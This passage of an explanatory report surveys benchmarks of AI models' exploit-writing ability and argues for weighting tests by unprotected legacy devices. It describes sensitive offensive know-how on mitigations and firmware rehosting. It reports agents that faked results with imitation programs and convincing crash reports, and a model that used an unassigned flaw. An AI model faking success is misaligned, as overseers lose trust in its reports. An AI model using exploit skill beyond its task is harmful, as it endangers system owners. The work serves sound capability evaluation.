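# Weighting AI Exploit Tests by the Number of Unprotected Legacy Systems Still in Use

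## Why the choice of targets decides what an exploit test shows

An exploit test measures whether an AI model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. AI developers use the results to decide who may use a model and under what safeguards. Anthropic limited the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) gives the model's skill at developing exploits as one of the main reasons.

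In an exploit test, a model tries to exploit a set of targets, each a program or device in one stated configuration. Many prominent tests use browsers and operating systems with strong protections. Attackers also target routers, industrial controllers and neglected servers with few protections, and a model's results can differ widely between the two kinds of target.

### Memory errors and exploits

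A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, for example by putting five characters into a space meant for four, or by using a block of memory after returning it to the system. Programmers using C and C++ must prevent these errors themselves, and most operating systems and browsers are written largely in those languages. The US National Security Agency's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) cites Microsoft's finding that memory errors made up 70 percent of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018, and a similar share at Google for the Chrome browser.

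An exploit is an input or a program that uses a flaw to get the attacker something the system should refuse. The flaw only makes this possible. According to the NSA, an attacker usually first finds an input that crashes the program, then studies the code to work out what a more carefully made input could do. In the worst case, it could let the attacker take control of the whole machine.

Crashing a system can be very different from controlling it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report two old flaws that the model found in free operating systems. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD lets a remote attacker crash the machine repeatedly, which can take a service offline but gives no control. The 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD lets an attacker anywhere on the internet, without an account, take complete control of a server that runs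 a common file-sharing service.

Tests differ in which of these outcomes they count. Lee and Brumley (2026) point out in *ExploitBench* that CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 flaws, measures success mainly by crashes. Their benchmark grades 16 abilities in five tiers, from running the faulty line of code to running any instructions the attacker chooses. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) hide a secret value where only code with illegitimate privileges can read it, and count a success only when the model retrieves it. A crash rate from one test and a control rate from another therefore measure different things, even for the same model.

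Flaws also differ in who knows about them. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker. An N-day is public and patched, but still present on systems that haven't installed the patch. A system's patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and the system installing it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, consider N-days more dangerous in some ways, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

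Some flaws involve no memory error. For example, a login page that lets a visitor in without a password has a logic flaw, and the protections described next do little to stop an attacker from exploiting it.

### The protections

A mitigation leaves a memory error in place but makes it harder to turn into an attack. The standard tools for building Linux software have supported four of the relevant mitigations since 2005 or earlier, according to the dates in *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (Yu, Del Nin and colleagues, 2022).

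- Non-executable memory marks the areas that hold data, so that the processor will not run their contents as instructions.
- A stack canary is a secret value that a program places next to the record of where to resume when a function ends. If an overflow has changed the value by then, the program stops.
- Address randomization puts code and data at different addresses on each run, so that an attacker cannot know beforehand where anything is.
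- Read-only relocation tables protect the list of addresses through which a program finds functions in shared libraries. The system locks all or part of the list against writing before the program starts its work.

Attackers can get around non-executable memory and address randomization, but the NSA says both make an exploit much harder to develop and less likely to succeed.

Sandboxing confines a program, or part of one, so that an attacker who takes it over gains little else. A recurring example in AI tests is V8, which runs web pages' JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. Its sandbox isolates the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects from the rest of the browser.

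Newer protections work in the processor. With memory tagging, each block of memory has a secret tag, and the hardware blocks any access with the wrong tag. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a version that is always on in every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air and covers the kernel (the core of the operating system) and more than 70 other processes.

CHERI, a processor technology from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, goes further. Its pointers, the values a program uses to refer to memory, have fixed bounds and cannot be forged. Programmers can adapt existing C and C++ code to it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions (CHERI)*. In a demonstration in *Two Stories for "What is CHERI?"*, a program that writes one byte too many ran to the end normally on an ordinary OpenBSD desktop, but on a CHERI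 machine the processor caught the error and the program stopped. Very few devices have this protection so far. The first chips for CHERIoT, a variant for small connected devices, were announced in March 2026, and the CHERI Research Centre is still working on a standard for RISC-V, an open processor design.

Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Python, check memory use automatically, which prevents most memory errors. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls them the most comprehensive mitigation available. Some errors remain possible because these languages let programmers bypass the checks for tasks that need direct access to memory. Carlini and colleagues report a memory error in code that bypasses the checks, in a program written in a memory-safe language that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines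 apart. Claude Mythos Preview found the error but could not build a working exploit for it.

Which of these protections a target has may matter as well as how many. Carlini and colleagues expect mitigations to become less effective against AI models if they mostly make an attack tedious, because models can work through tedious steps at scale. They expect hard barriers, in which they include kernel address randomization, to stay important. This forecast comes from people who had observed one model at work, but it is a good reason for testers to list the mitigations on each target instead of calling it "protected".

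### Two populations of systems

The installed base of computing, meaning all the copies of a product or type of product in use at a given time, includes a well-protected population, such as browsers and phones, and a much less protected one. Firefox, for example, downloads fixes in the background and needs only a restart to apply them. Xiao and colleagues describe it as close to the best case for defenders. For the flaws they studied, the median time from a fix appearing in the public source code to its release was 19 days.

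Industrial controllers, medical devices and connected household equipment make up much of the other population. Some stay in service for decades. Their owners may have to wait for a fixed maintenance window, depend on the vendor for firmware (built-in software) changes, or have promised customers that the equipment will not stop. Many of these devices also shipped with few mitigations. Yu and colleagues found stack canaries in 85.3% of program files in Debian, a desktop version of Linux, and in 29.7% of program files in the firmware of Linux-based devices.

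Age, missing patches and missing mitigations are three separate properties, so "legacy" doesn't accurately describe every system in the second population. As of April 2026, even a current, fully patched FreeBSD server loaded its kernel at the same address every time. Carlini and colleagues write that their exploits worked on fully hardened systems with all defences on. For FreeBSD, that can be true even though the system lacks kernel address randomization, which Linux has had for years. It is also common for a new system with many mitigations to lack a patch, such as a Windows Server 2025 machine that has missed last month's updates.

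Installing every available patch on a router does not give it mitigations such as stack canaries. Here, a hardened target has the standard modern mitigations for its kind switched on and current patches applied, except any patch for the flaw under test. An unprotected target lacks most standard mitigations, whatever its age. A legacy system is still in use but is old, rarely updated or no longer supported by its maker, and it may or may not be an unprotected target.

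### A score is an average over targets

Suppose an invented model succeeds on 40% of unprotected targets and 2% of hardened ones. If *w* is the weight of the unprotected targets, the share that they contribute to the overall score, then

score = 0.40 × *w* + 0.02 × (1 − *w*).

The model scores 21% on an even mix of unprotected and hardened targets, 5.8% when one target in ten is unprotected, and 36.2% when nine in ten are. Its skill on each kind of target is the same in all three cases. Every ten percentage points of weight that testers move from hardened to unprotected targets add 3.8 points to the score.

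A reader also cannot tell from the total score how well a model does on each kind of target. A score of 5.8% could come from this model on the mostly hardened mix, or from a different model that succeeds on 5.8% of each kind. Readers need separate results for each kind to distinguish the two.

Existing benchmarks have weights too, even if nobody chose them. The 898 tasks that Wang and colleagues assembled are 58% ordinary programs, 21% V8 and 21% Linux kernel. Those proportions depend on which flaws the team could collect from public sources and reproduce, and are unrelated to how many machines run each kind of software. Of 403 candidate flaws in V8, for example, 185 were kept. All 41 flaws in the benchmark by Lee and Brumley are in V8, so a single hardened target gets the entire weight. Neither benchmark includes a router or an industrial controller.

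Either set of targets can be a good choice, depending on what the testers want to know.

### Three purposes of a test

Testers who want to know the most a model can do need targets hard enough that even the best model fails on some of them. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure what Claude Mythos Preview could do when Anthropic released it. V8 suits this purpose well. Lee and Brumley left every deployed mitigation on, and for each flaw in their set, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit against the deployed version. Such a test also has to prevent refusals, so Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the developers' safeguards off.

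A model that succeeds on a hardened target can probably exploit easier ones too. Xiao and colleagues argue similarly that if attackers can use even Firefox's short patch gap, the longer gaps of most other software must also be too long. But failure on a hardened target doesn't show that the model would fail on easier ones. A tester who tried the invented model only on hardened targets would report 2% and would not find out about the 40%.

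A different purpose is to estimate how much harm a model could add today. For this, the targets should resemble the systems that attackers can reach, directly from the internet or from inside a network they have already entered, in roughly the same proportions. This requires data on the installed base and weights calculated from it. The estimate also needs a baseline. If attackers with existing tools already succeed on 35% of the unprotected targets, the invented model's 40% adds five percentage points, rather than the 40 it would add to a baseline of zero. An exploit is also only one step in an attack. Xiao and colleagues note that the attacker still has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

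What counts as a success also depends on the purpose of the test. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview obtained the secret value on 226 tasks, using the flaw it had been given on 157 of them and some other flaw on the rest. The team used the lower figure as its main result, partly because it allows a controlled comparison between models. The higher figure seems better for estimating harm, since it matters little to the owner of a compromised machine which flaw let the attacker in.

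The two benchmark teams also disagree about switching mitigations off. Wang and colleagues do it so that they can test the same flaws with and without protections and isolate the difference. Lee and Brumley object that disabling a deployed mitigation, such as the V8 sandbox, changes the ability under test. Their objection is strong when the goal is to measure the upper limit of a model's skill, because browser users have that sandbox on by default. It is weaker when the goal is to estimate harm, because an ordinary program without stack canaries or address randomization resembles the software on many routers, at least in its protections.

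In a test that compares models, the targets should cover a range of difficulty, so that the models do not all score near 0% or 100%, and the conditions should be the same for every model. The targets do not need to resemble the installed base. Lee and Brumley give every model the same six tools and a limit of 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one action. They limited turns rather than hours because some models got through about eight times as many turns as others under the other benchmark's two-hour limit.

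Even when two models are tested under identical conditions, their ranking can depend on the mix of targets. Suppose a second hypothetical model succeeds on 30% of unprotected targets and 8% of hardened ones. On an even mix it scores 19%, below the first model's 21%. When only one target in ten is unprotected, it scores 10.2%, compared with 5.8% for the first. The first model ranks higher only when more than 37.5% of the targets are unprotected.

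## How protections change AI success rates

Real models' results differ between protected and unprotected targets much as the invented models' results do. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues ran seven models on ExploitGym with mitigations off, then repeated the solved tasks with mitigations on. Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45. Four weaker models had 38 successes in total with mitigations off and none with them on.

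ExploitBench, from the same month, covers only hardened software. It shows why testers choose it and how little they learn from such a test about weaker models.

### ExploitBench: one hardened target

Lee and Brumley wanted to know how far a model gets against software that professional attackers find difficult, so they tested it on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Edge and the server software Node.js. V8 runs on billions of devices, and its developers designed several of its mitigations together with the engine. Other benchmarks used small programs or wrappers built for automated bug-hunting, and success on those might not carry over to a browser. With V8 in its normal configuration, the model faces much the same obstacles as a real attacker.

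For each of the 41 flaws, the model received V8's source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw, but no input that triggers it. Nine models made three attempts at each flaw, and Lee and Brumley combined the steps reached across the three attempts. Grading is automatic, and a submission earns credit for most of the advanced steps only if it succeeds in three rounds, with memory arranged differently each time. Under that rule, 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses earned no credit.

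The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached at least one step in each tier. The last column counts only the final step, in which the attacker runs code of their choice.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Progress inside the V8 sandbox | Progress beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
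| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reaching the faulty code mostly requires reading the patch, so the first column is not very informative. Five of the eight public models made progress inside the sandbox, but only GPT-5.5 escaped it, on two flaws. Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have helped, because failed attempts ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. Better software around the model helped slightly. With OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code.

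Mythos Preview can exploit more flaws than the 18 it succeeded on in the first set of runs. In a second set, with occasional reminders to keep going or to wrap up, it succeeded on 16. Cheng and colleagues count 21 different flaws across the two sets.

Lee and Brumley conclude that public models, given a known V8 flaw and its patch, do not reliably build what an attacker needs to escape the sandbox. This is a narrower claim than that public models could hardly write exploits in May 2026, which the last column alone might suggest. Their benchmark does not measure how the same models would do against a program with no sandbox.

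### From 18 flaws to a perfect score

In June, the research group Epoch AI counted ExploitBench and ExploitGym among the new cyber benchmarks on which scores were not close to the maximum. On June 26, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the new model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. On September 1, less than four months after the benchmark's publication, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's next model, Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, and the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

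ExploitBench can no longer rank the strongest models, because no future model can beat a score of 100%, but it can still separate weaker ones. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

The perfect score needs some qualification because it combines the abilities Astra showed over five attempts per flaw, as the security company Socket explains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The flaws are also public, so they may have been in a model's training data. In one task Socket describes, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known one and used that to run its code instead.

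OpenAI responded to the concern about training data by building an internal set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra used these flaws to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, with far fewer output tokens, and it also found and used two zero-days. V8 tests can therefore still separate strong models as long as testers keep supplying new flaws, but the fixed list of 41 no longer does.

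Full marks on ExploitBench fall short of taking over a whole browser. Cheng and colleagues compare the top step to controlling one tab. GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on the benchmark, yet in separate tests on Chromium and Firefox it found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but no complete exploit chain, according to OpenAI. Astra did build a complete chain against a hardened browser in expert-led tests, which is part of why OpenAI designated it Critical for cybersecurity.

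### ExploitGym: the same flaws with protections off and on

ExploitGym gives the model the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The model has two hours to attack a separate copy of the program. Wang and colleagues can switch two protections on or off for each kind of software.

- For the 520 tasks on ordinary programs, such as the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL, the switches control address randomization and stack canaries.
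- For the 185 tasks on V8, they control address randomization and the V8 sandbox.
- For the 193 tasks on the Linux kernel, they control kernel address randomization and a restriction on user namespaces, a feature through which ordinary users can reach more of the kernel.

The team first ran every model on the full benchmark with these protections off, then turned them on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. Each arrow in the table goes from the number of tasks solved with protections off to the number solved with them on. A single 0 means the model solved no tasks with protections off, so there was nothing to rerun.

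| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All tasks (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 | 7 → 0 |
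| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 → 0 |

When protections were turned on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 kept 18% and GPT-5.4 kept 6%. This widened the relative gaps between models. Mythos Preview solved about three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4 without protections and 15 times as many with them.

No single factor converts a model's score with protections on into its score with them off. The number of successful exploits with protections off was 3.5 times the number with them on for Mythos Preview, 5.7 times for GPT-5.5 and 18 times for GPT-5.4. The other four models had no successes with protections on, so the ratio can't be calculated for them.

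The effect of protections also depended on the software. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its successes on V8 but 23% on ordinary programs, while GPT-5.5 kept its largest share, 36%, on the kernel. The samples are small, especially for the kernel, but they do not suggest that protections always reduce a model's successes most on a browser engine.

Wang and colleagues describe one of GPT-5.4's successes against V8. The original bug report was for a crash that occurred only in a version of V8 built for debugging, and the same input produced a harmless error in the normal version. GPT-5.4 still developed the bug into an exploit that ran its own code when protections were off, but it could not do so when they were on.

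ExploitBench gives partial credit to models that never reach full control, but this credit is a poor guide to success without the sandbox. Gemini 3.1 Pro made progress inside the sandbox on 16 flaws, more than any other public model, and Opus 4.7 did so on 12. In ExploitGym, with the sandbox off, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved two V8 tasks and Opus 4.7 solved three, while GPT-5.5 solved 27. The comparison is imperfect because the two benchmarks use different sets of flaws and allow different numbers of attempts. Wang and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 often stopped early after concluding that the flaw could not be exploited. Whatever the cause, the gap appeared only when the models were tested with the protections off.

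### How far the comparison can be trusted

The biggest weakness is that each model had one attempt per task, and the team reran only the successes. Because models do not solve the same task every time, some successes would have disappeared in a second run even with the protections unchanged, and the published comparison cannot separate that loss from the effect of the protections. Models might also have solved some of the tasks they first failed, but the team did not rerun those. Both problems make the counts with protections on too low.

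Two other benchmarks suggest how large this effect could be. Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three attempts on the 18 flaws it fully exploited in ExploitBench. GPT-5.6 was less consistent in *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which ran it three times on each of 20 tasks. The reported success rates imply seven successes in 60 runs, spread over five tasks, with no task solved all three times. At that rate, an unchanged second run would repeat a success only about 29% of the time.

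Such a low repeat rate could explain much of the drop for Mythos Preview, though its steadier results on ExploitBench make that unlikely. It could not easily explain why none of the four weaker models' 38 successes recurred, since a 29% repeat rate would have preserved about 11. This is evidence that the protections had a real effect on the group as a whole. The evidence for a single model can be much weaker. GLM-5.1 had only four successes, and at the same repeat rate there is about a one in four chance that none would recur.

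Wang and colleagues also write that, with protections on, agents still succeeded on 37 tasks on ordinary programs, 20 on V8 and 12 on the kernel. These totals add up each model's successes, so a task solved by two models counts twice. The number of different tasks solved is therefore between 50 and 69.

ExploitGym targets can still have some protections when the benchmark's protection switches are off. The switches for ordinary programs do not include non-executable memory or read-only relocation tables, for example. A device that also lacks those might be easier to exploit than anything in the benchmark.

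The main counts probably understate what the models could do with protections off, partly because runs were limited to two hours. When the team gave Mythos Preview six hours, it kept solving new tasks without levelling off, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. The table also counts only exploits of the assigned flaw. Opus 4.6 retrieved the secret value on 36 tasks, but it used a different flaw on 21 of them.

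All the targets are server and desktop software on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. The benchmark leaves out routers, industrial controllers, Windows and phones.

### Later results, including open-weight models

Wijayadi and colleagues (November 2026) provide a newer comparison with and without protections. Their 100 tasks come from 53 open-source projects. The model receives the compiled program from before and after a patch, without the source code, much as an attacker would when a company releases a security update. It must find the flaw by comparing the two versions and then exploit the older one.

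GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw on 88 tasks and exploited the program on 20. Claude Opus 5 triggered it on 85 and exploited the program on six. The team then rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, adding stack canaries, address randomization, non-executable memory, read-only relocation tables and extra checks on common functions. GPT-5.6 exploited two of the rebuilt programs.

On the same 20 programs, the number of flaws the model could trigger fell only from 18 to 15. The protections took effect almost entirely after the crash. In one case the model still caused the memory error, but the canary check stopped the program before the model could take control. A benchmark that measures success by crashes would have shown a modest effect, even though the number of exploits fell by nine-tenths.

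The fall from 20 to two has the same weakness as the ExploitGym comparison, since the team again chose the tasks because the model had solved them once. Wijayadi and colleagues say the difference also reflects variation in the model's search and technical failures in delivering the attack. With a repeat rate of 29%, the model would have solved roughly six of the 20 tasks again if nothing had changed. A fall from six to two is still a decline, but it is much less certain.

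Other recent results also show that mitigations do not stop the strongest systems. *Aftershock* (2026) reports that AI agents used memory errors in the Linux kernel to gain higher privileges on Android with its production mitigations on. The kind of target still matters, though. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security evaluator Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover and exploit serious zero-days in real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases, but had clear limitations against hardened targets.

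Weak performance on hardened targets matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them without safety filters. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can block misuse. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every exploit attempt.

Open-weight models have improved quickly on ExploitGym. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved four tasks in May. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists newer public results on a version with 869 tasks and a six-hour limit, where GLM-5.2 solved 39 and GLM-5.3 solved 130. The longer limit explains little of this improvement, since GPT-5.5's total rose only from 120 to 129. GLM-5.3 roughly matched GPT-5.5 but was still far behind GPT-5.6 Sol (293) and Claude Mythos 5 (247).

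Better software around the model again increased the number of tasks solved. Wang, Guo and colleagues built a system that divides an exploit into stages, supplies expert knowledge for each stage and tries up to three routes in parallel. With it, GLM-5.2 solved 79 of 225 tasks at an average cost of $4.80 per task. GLM-5.3 solved 157 of 485, the same number that Mythos Preview had solved in May. The conditions were more generous than Mythos Preview's, with eight hours per task and tasks chosen by the team's security experts, so the two models are not necessarily equally capable. But these counts are a lower bound for the full benchmark, because the system did not attempt the remaining tasks.

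These results appear to use ExploitGym's default setting, with mitigations off. The evidence for open-weight models on hardened V8 is much less impressive. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes open-weight models further trained to write exploits. On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, they went beyond triggering a flaw and built some of the early steps of an exploit, but did not escape the sandbox or gain full control.

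An absence of protections does not guarantee success either. The open-weight model Kimi K3 triggered 64 of the 100 flaws in CyberBinGym but exploited none, even without added hardening. When given a description of the flaw, it produced one exploit in 50 tasks. Compiled programs without source code are harder to analyse, which may be why Kimi K3 did so much worse than GLM-5.3 did on ExploitGym.

### What a hardened-only test misses

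GLM-5.2 is an example of the problem. Epoch AI reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular estimate its cyber abilities to be between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 kept none of its 15 successes when Wang and colleagues switched protections on. If GLM-5.2 is similar, it would probably score at or near zero on a test that used only hardened targets. Yet GLM-5.2 solved 39 ExploitGym tasks with an ordinary coding tool, and 79 with a specialised system that costs less than five dollars per task.

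A score of zero on hardened targets is therefore weak evidence that a model adds little danger. Four of the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested would have looked identical on hardened targets alone, with no successes. With protections off, they ranged from four successes to 15, and Opus 4.6 retrieved the secret value on more than twice that many tasks.

In May, eight of the nine models in ExploitBench's main comparison scored zero for full control. By September, Astra had reached the maximum, which left no room to measure further improvement. Hardened targets difficult enough to challenge the next leading model would probably give even more of the weaker models a zero. Testers would have to add unprotected targets to measure what those models can do against systems without protections.

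## Whether success on modern software carries over to embedded and industrial devices

Testers could leave routers and industrial controllers out of exploit tests if results on modern software reliably predicted results on those devices. This would require that any model able to exploit a hardened browser could also exploit anything less protected.

The cyber tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include ExploitBench, ExploitGym, a set of 183 flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines, and expert-led attacks on hardened browsers and operating systems. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147 and OSS-Fuzz, which covers open-source software. Anyone who uses these results to judge the danger to a ten-year-old router assumes that success on these targets carries over to older embedded devices.

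### The case for carry-over

Mitigations add steps to an attack, so a model that can complete every step should also succeed when some aren't needed. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) report that their AI agent spent two days failing to get past one protection in a hardened Linux kernel, until a human expert found a way. By contrast, they write that FreeBSD lacks stack canaries by default, as well as kernel address randomization, so an exploit there takes little more than a usable memory error.

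Devices also share code with ordinary computers. Firmware often contains an old copy of an open-source project, such as a network component, without the project's later security fixes. A model trained on information about the original project may therefore be able to identify some of the device's flaws.

This reasoning works well if mitigations are the only difference between the two targets. But a router often has a different type of processor from a PC, its maker may not publish the source code, and its software may not start without the router's hardware. Browser tests don't measure the skills a model may need to overcome these obstacles.

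### ReproBench: starting from a catalogue number

Most exploit tests give the model a target that is already running. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBench*, gave agents only a CVE number, which identifies a known flaw in a public catalogue. The agent had to do the rest, in six phases:

1. find out which device and version have the flaw
2. obtain the firmware
3. unpack it
4. identify the faulty program inside
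5. get that program running on the test computer, which researchers call rehosting
6. trigger the flaw.

The benchmark covers 30 flaws, 22 in routers and the rest in cameras, range extenders and similar equipment. None is in an industrial controller. Ten are memory errors, ten let an attacker insert commands, and ten let an attacker bypass a login or other access check. Five models made three attempts at each flaw, for 450 runs. An AI grader scored the files and logs from each run, and gave no credit for the last two phases unless the device's real software was running.

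The test required less exploit skill than ExploitBench does. For a memory error, a crash was enough, and He and colleagues chose flaws with plenty of public information, such as advisories and demonstration code. Even so, only eight of the 150 flaw-model pairings (5.3%) succeeded. The table counts the flaws for which a model's best attempt earned at least 15 of the 20 points for a phase.

| Model | Average score (out of 100) | Ran the real software (of 30) | Triggered the flaw (of 30) |
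|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | 7 | 5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 52.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.6 | 1 | 1 |

In 204 runs (45.3%), the agent wrote its own program to imitate the flaw instead of running the device's software. These imitations often came with valid crash signals and convincing reports, so a less careful grader could have counted them as successes. In another 93 runs (20.7%), the agent identified the faulty program but could not get it working on the test computer. The agent failed to obtain the right firmware in 75 runs (16.7%) and failed to unpack it in 36 (8.0%).

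These failures came mostly from trouble obtaining, unpacking and running the firmware rather than from reasoning about memory. Firmware for ARM or MIPS processors needs an emulator, a program that imitates one processor on another, to run on a different type of computer. It may also depend on settings and hardware that exist only on the device. Some makers encrypt the firmware file, and for one D-Link flaw the AI found the right tool to unpack it in only four of 15 runs. In other cases the AI gave up too soon. For a Xiaomi flaw, it assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable, but in the remaining run it checked and found the file on Xiaomi's public download server.

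Once the real software was running, the models triggered the flaw in eight of 11 cases. The sample is small, and these devices were probably easier than average, but the result suggests that rehosting was a bigger obstacle than triggering the flaw.

The eight successes involve only five flaws. Three models succeeded on a Xiaomi router whose processor type matched the test computer's, so they needed no emulator. Two succeeded on MikroTik's router operating system, which the company also offers for virtual machines. Only GLM-5.2 succeeded on the other three flaws, by writing software to stand in for functions the device normally provides. He et al. conclude that success is possible only when the processor types match, but their own results include three exceptions, the GLM-5.2 successes that used emulation.

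The ranking of models is also evidence that success doesn't simply carry over. GLM-5.2 triggered five flaws and GPT-5.5 triggered one, although GPT-5.5 solved more than three times as many tasks as GLM-5.2 on ExploitGym. He et al. say GLM-5.2 did better because it searched longer for firmware, had better fallback plans and resorted to imitation less readily. Its runs lasted 25 minutes on average, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

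Technical failures may explain part of GPT-5.5's low score. He et al. attribute 15 failed runs to such problems in their main results, but their appendix lists 81 runs that failed this way and left no record of the session, including 35 of GPT-5.5's 90 runs. Removing all 81 from the total would still leave a low success rate of 4.3% (16 of 369 runs).

### Whether the same failures would stop an attacker

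An attacker can avoid rehosting by buying the device and running the software on its own hardware. If the maker no longer offers the firmware for download, the attacker may be able to copy it from the device. One router can be enough to prepare an attack on every router of the same model and version, so the purchase price matters little when many are in use. Industrial controllers can be much harder to obtain, and an attacker may need the machinery around a controller to see what an attack would do.

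An attacker who can reach a live device over the internet can try an attack without having a copy of the device. This works best for flaws that let the attacker insert commands or skip a login, because the device's response often shows whether the attempt succeeded. Memory errors are harder to exploit this way because the attacker cannot see inside the program, and a failed attempt may crash the device and alert its owner.

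Because He and colleagues did not give any agent a physical device, the 5.3% success rate probably underestimates what these models could do for an attacker who has one. It is hard to say by how much, because having the device does not remove all of the work. Without a public exploit, someone still has to unpack the firmware and find the faulty program, and agents in ReproBench often failed before they got that far.

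The estimate is also low for AI in general, because ReproBench did not include the strongest models of 2026, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US government institute that tests AI, reported that GLM-5.2, the best model in ReproBench, scored 24% on ExploitBench (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The most capable models in the same assessment exploited an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run their own code. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performs about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before it.

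Stronger models might search longer and handle unfamiliar tools better, which would help with many of the failures in ReproBench. But He et al. found that the stronger models they tested did not necessarily avoid imitation more often. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task and the models' default behaviour rather than a lack of ability. If they are right, better instructions might help as much as a better model, and an attacker could supply such instructions.

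### VEXAIoT: attacks with public exploits

A July 2026 test had almost the opposite result. *VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) reported success in 95% of 260 attacks on two deliberately insecure systems. IoTGoat is a training system that imitates a connected device, and Metasploitable2 is a Linux system. The published rates imply 189 successes in 200 attacks on IoTGoat and 58 in 60 on Metasploitable2. Most attacks took less than two minutes.

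The system had two AI agents. The first scanned the target, looked up public exploits for each service it found, and planned the order of attacks with the help of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking. The second chose tools or exploit scripts and ran them. If an attack failed, the first agent passed back the error so the second could try another approach.

The models in VEXAIoT needed much less skill than those in ReproBench because their targets were already running and were designed to be easy to attack. The agents could also use existing exploits instead of writing new ones, and their instructions described the available tools. The ten attack scenarios included intercepting network traffic and taking a service offline, so a success did not always mean control of the device.

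VEXAIoT's results are relevant to real attacks because attackers can often use public exploits against old devices. However, the results do not show how much the AI added. Swinea and colleagues automated a process that a person could carry out with the same scanning tool and exploit database, and an ordinary script might also do well on targets this easy.

The gap between 5.3% and 95% comes mainly from how much work the testers had done beforehand, not from better protection on ReproBench's devices. A result for "connected devices" is hard to interpret unless the testers report whether they gave the model a running target, a firmware file or only a flaw's ID number.

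### Research on real firmware, with human help

In October 2026, Bajaj and colleagues described using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in small, real firmware images. Their work falls between the two benchmarks in realism, but it covers finding flaws rather than writing exploits, and they give no success rate for firmware. It is useful mainly for showing where the agents needed help.

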